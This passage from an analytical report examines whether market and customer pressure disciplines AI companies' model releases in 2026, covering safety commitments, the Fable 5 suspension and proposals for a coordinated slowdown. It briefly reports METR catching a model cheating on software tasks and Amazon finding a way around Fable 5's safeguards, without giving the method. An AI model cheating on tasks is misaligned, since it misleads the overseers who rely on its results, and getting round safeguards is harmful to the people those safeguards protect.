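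There is other evidence that AI companies release models in haste. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. OpenAI released the model anyway, though METR was reassured that the company seemed able to detect such behavior. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 without any safety information. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*, a weak source, reports that Anthropic dropped a binding promise to pause training if its models outpaced its safety controls.

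Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also shut down the research model involved and restricted access to it.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

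OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model so it could improve security. It added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't by itself make it safe.

The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the companies had not released the models, which counts against the simplest version of the deployment-pressure argument. Fear of losing customers may have had little to do with it.

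### Have customers' demands changed a release?

The Fable 5 case comes closest to a customer stopping a release. Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models through its cloud, found a way around the new model's safeguards and reportedly shared its findings with the Trump administration (RANE, 2026). On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

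Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic also acknowledges that the new filter blocks more harmless requests. Amazon, a business partner, therefore helped bring about a change in the model's safeguards, but the government's order forced Anthropic to make it.

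Ordinary customers have mostly pressed for protection of their own data. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic annoyed some of them when it said it would have to keep Fable users' data for 30 days. Kharazian said regulators had set this rule and named it as one reason for Fable's disappointing uptake. West Virginia University (2026) told its researchers that a change in data retention had removed an objection that kept many clinical and personnel records off commercial AI models.

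Large buyers review a supplier's security before they sign, and a vendor that fails the review loses the sale without any public scandal. Anthropic told investors that it had 6,000 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, and many of them must have made such checks. Data on cancellations don't include these lost sales, so the record of scandals probably understates how much buyers already discipline AI vendors.

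But buyers check for harm to themselves, and their interests can conflict with other people's safety. If the 30-day rule helps investigators trace misuse, the customers who objected to it opposed a safeguard. Filters that block harmless requests also annoy the firms that pay for them. In the Pentagon dispute, the customer wanted fewer limits on what the model could do.

### Proposals to slow every company at once

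Some people in the industry think no company can solve this problem alone. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day.

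The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, such as ways to verify that rivals were complying. They did not ask any company to slow down, and said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from doing so by itself. This pressure applied to developing AI as much as to releasing it, and the signatories were worried about rivals rather than forgiving customers.

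Amodei went further in September, proposing independent evaluators inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. In November he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI could speed up its own development, and slow frontier development as a whole. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

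A rule that makes every company wait reduces the value of a head start. If that value fell from $200 million to $20 million, a $1 billion loss would be enough to deter an early release, and an ordinary fine or lawsuit could be that large. Penalties instead raise the loss from a failure. With a common wait, nobody needs to predict how customers or courts will react, but the rule does much less if foreign companies don't have to wait. American companies and officials fear that a slowdown would help China.

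*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals had a cool reception outside Anthropic. Skeptics also question the company's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that in June Anthropic called for the option of a pause, days after it reportedly filed to go public. A leading company could gain from rules that hold back its rivals, so the details of the rules need examining, but the collective problem is just as real.

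The events of 2026 give some support to the view that only the law can discipline AI companies. The government took Fable 5 off the market in three days and made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 first as a limited preview, and customers have done nothing comparable. But Nolan said the administration's restrictions had few rules and little transparency. If Anthropic was right that weaker models posed the same risk, the Fable 5 order penalized the company that had launched with unusually strong safeguards.

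### Does early release expose faults while they are small?

The main argument for releasing early is that real use reveals problems a company's own tests miss. Outsiders found the weakness in Fable 5 within days of its launch, and Anthropic fixed it in under three weeks. On the related question of development, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior, whereas researchers learn a great deal from current ones.

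This argument works only while the faults are small and reversible. A company can patch a filter, but it can't undo an attack already carried out with the model, or recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download.

A staged release offers much of the benefit of a full release at a lower risk. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to a random 1% of computers, the update would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. In the release example, a week's delay costs about $50 million, so a company might sensibly accept that delay to stage a release, even if it expected few customers to leave after a failure. Staging is less effective against deliberate misuse, because the trusted partners who try a model first are not the people most likely to abuse it.
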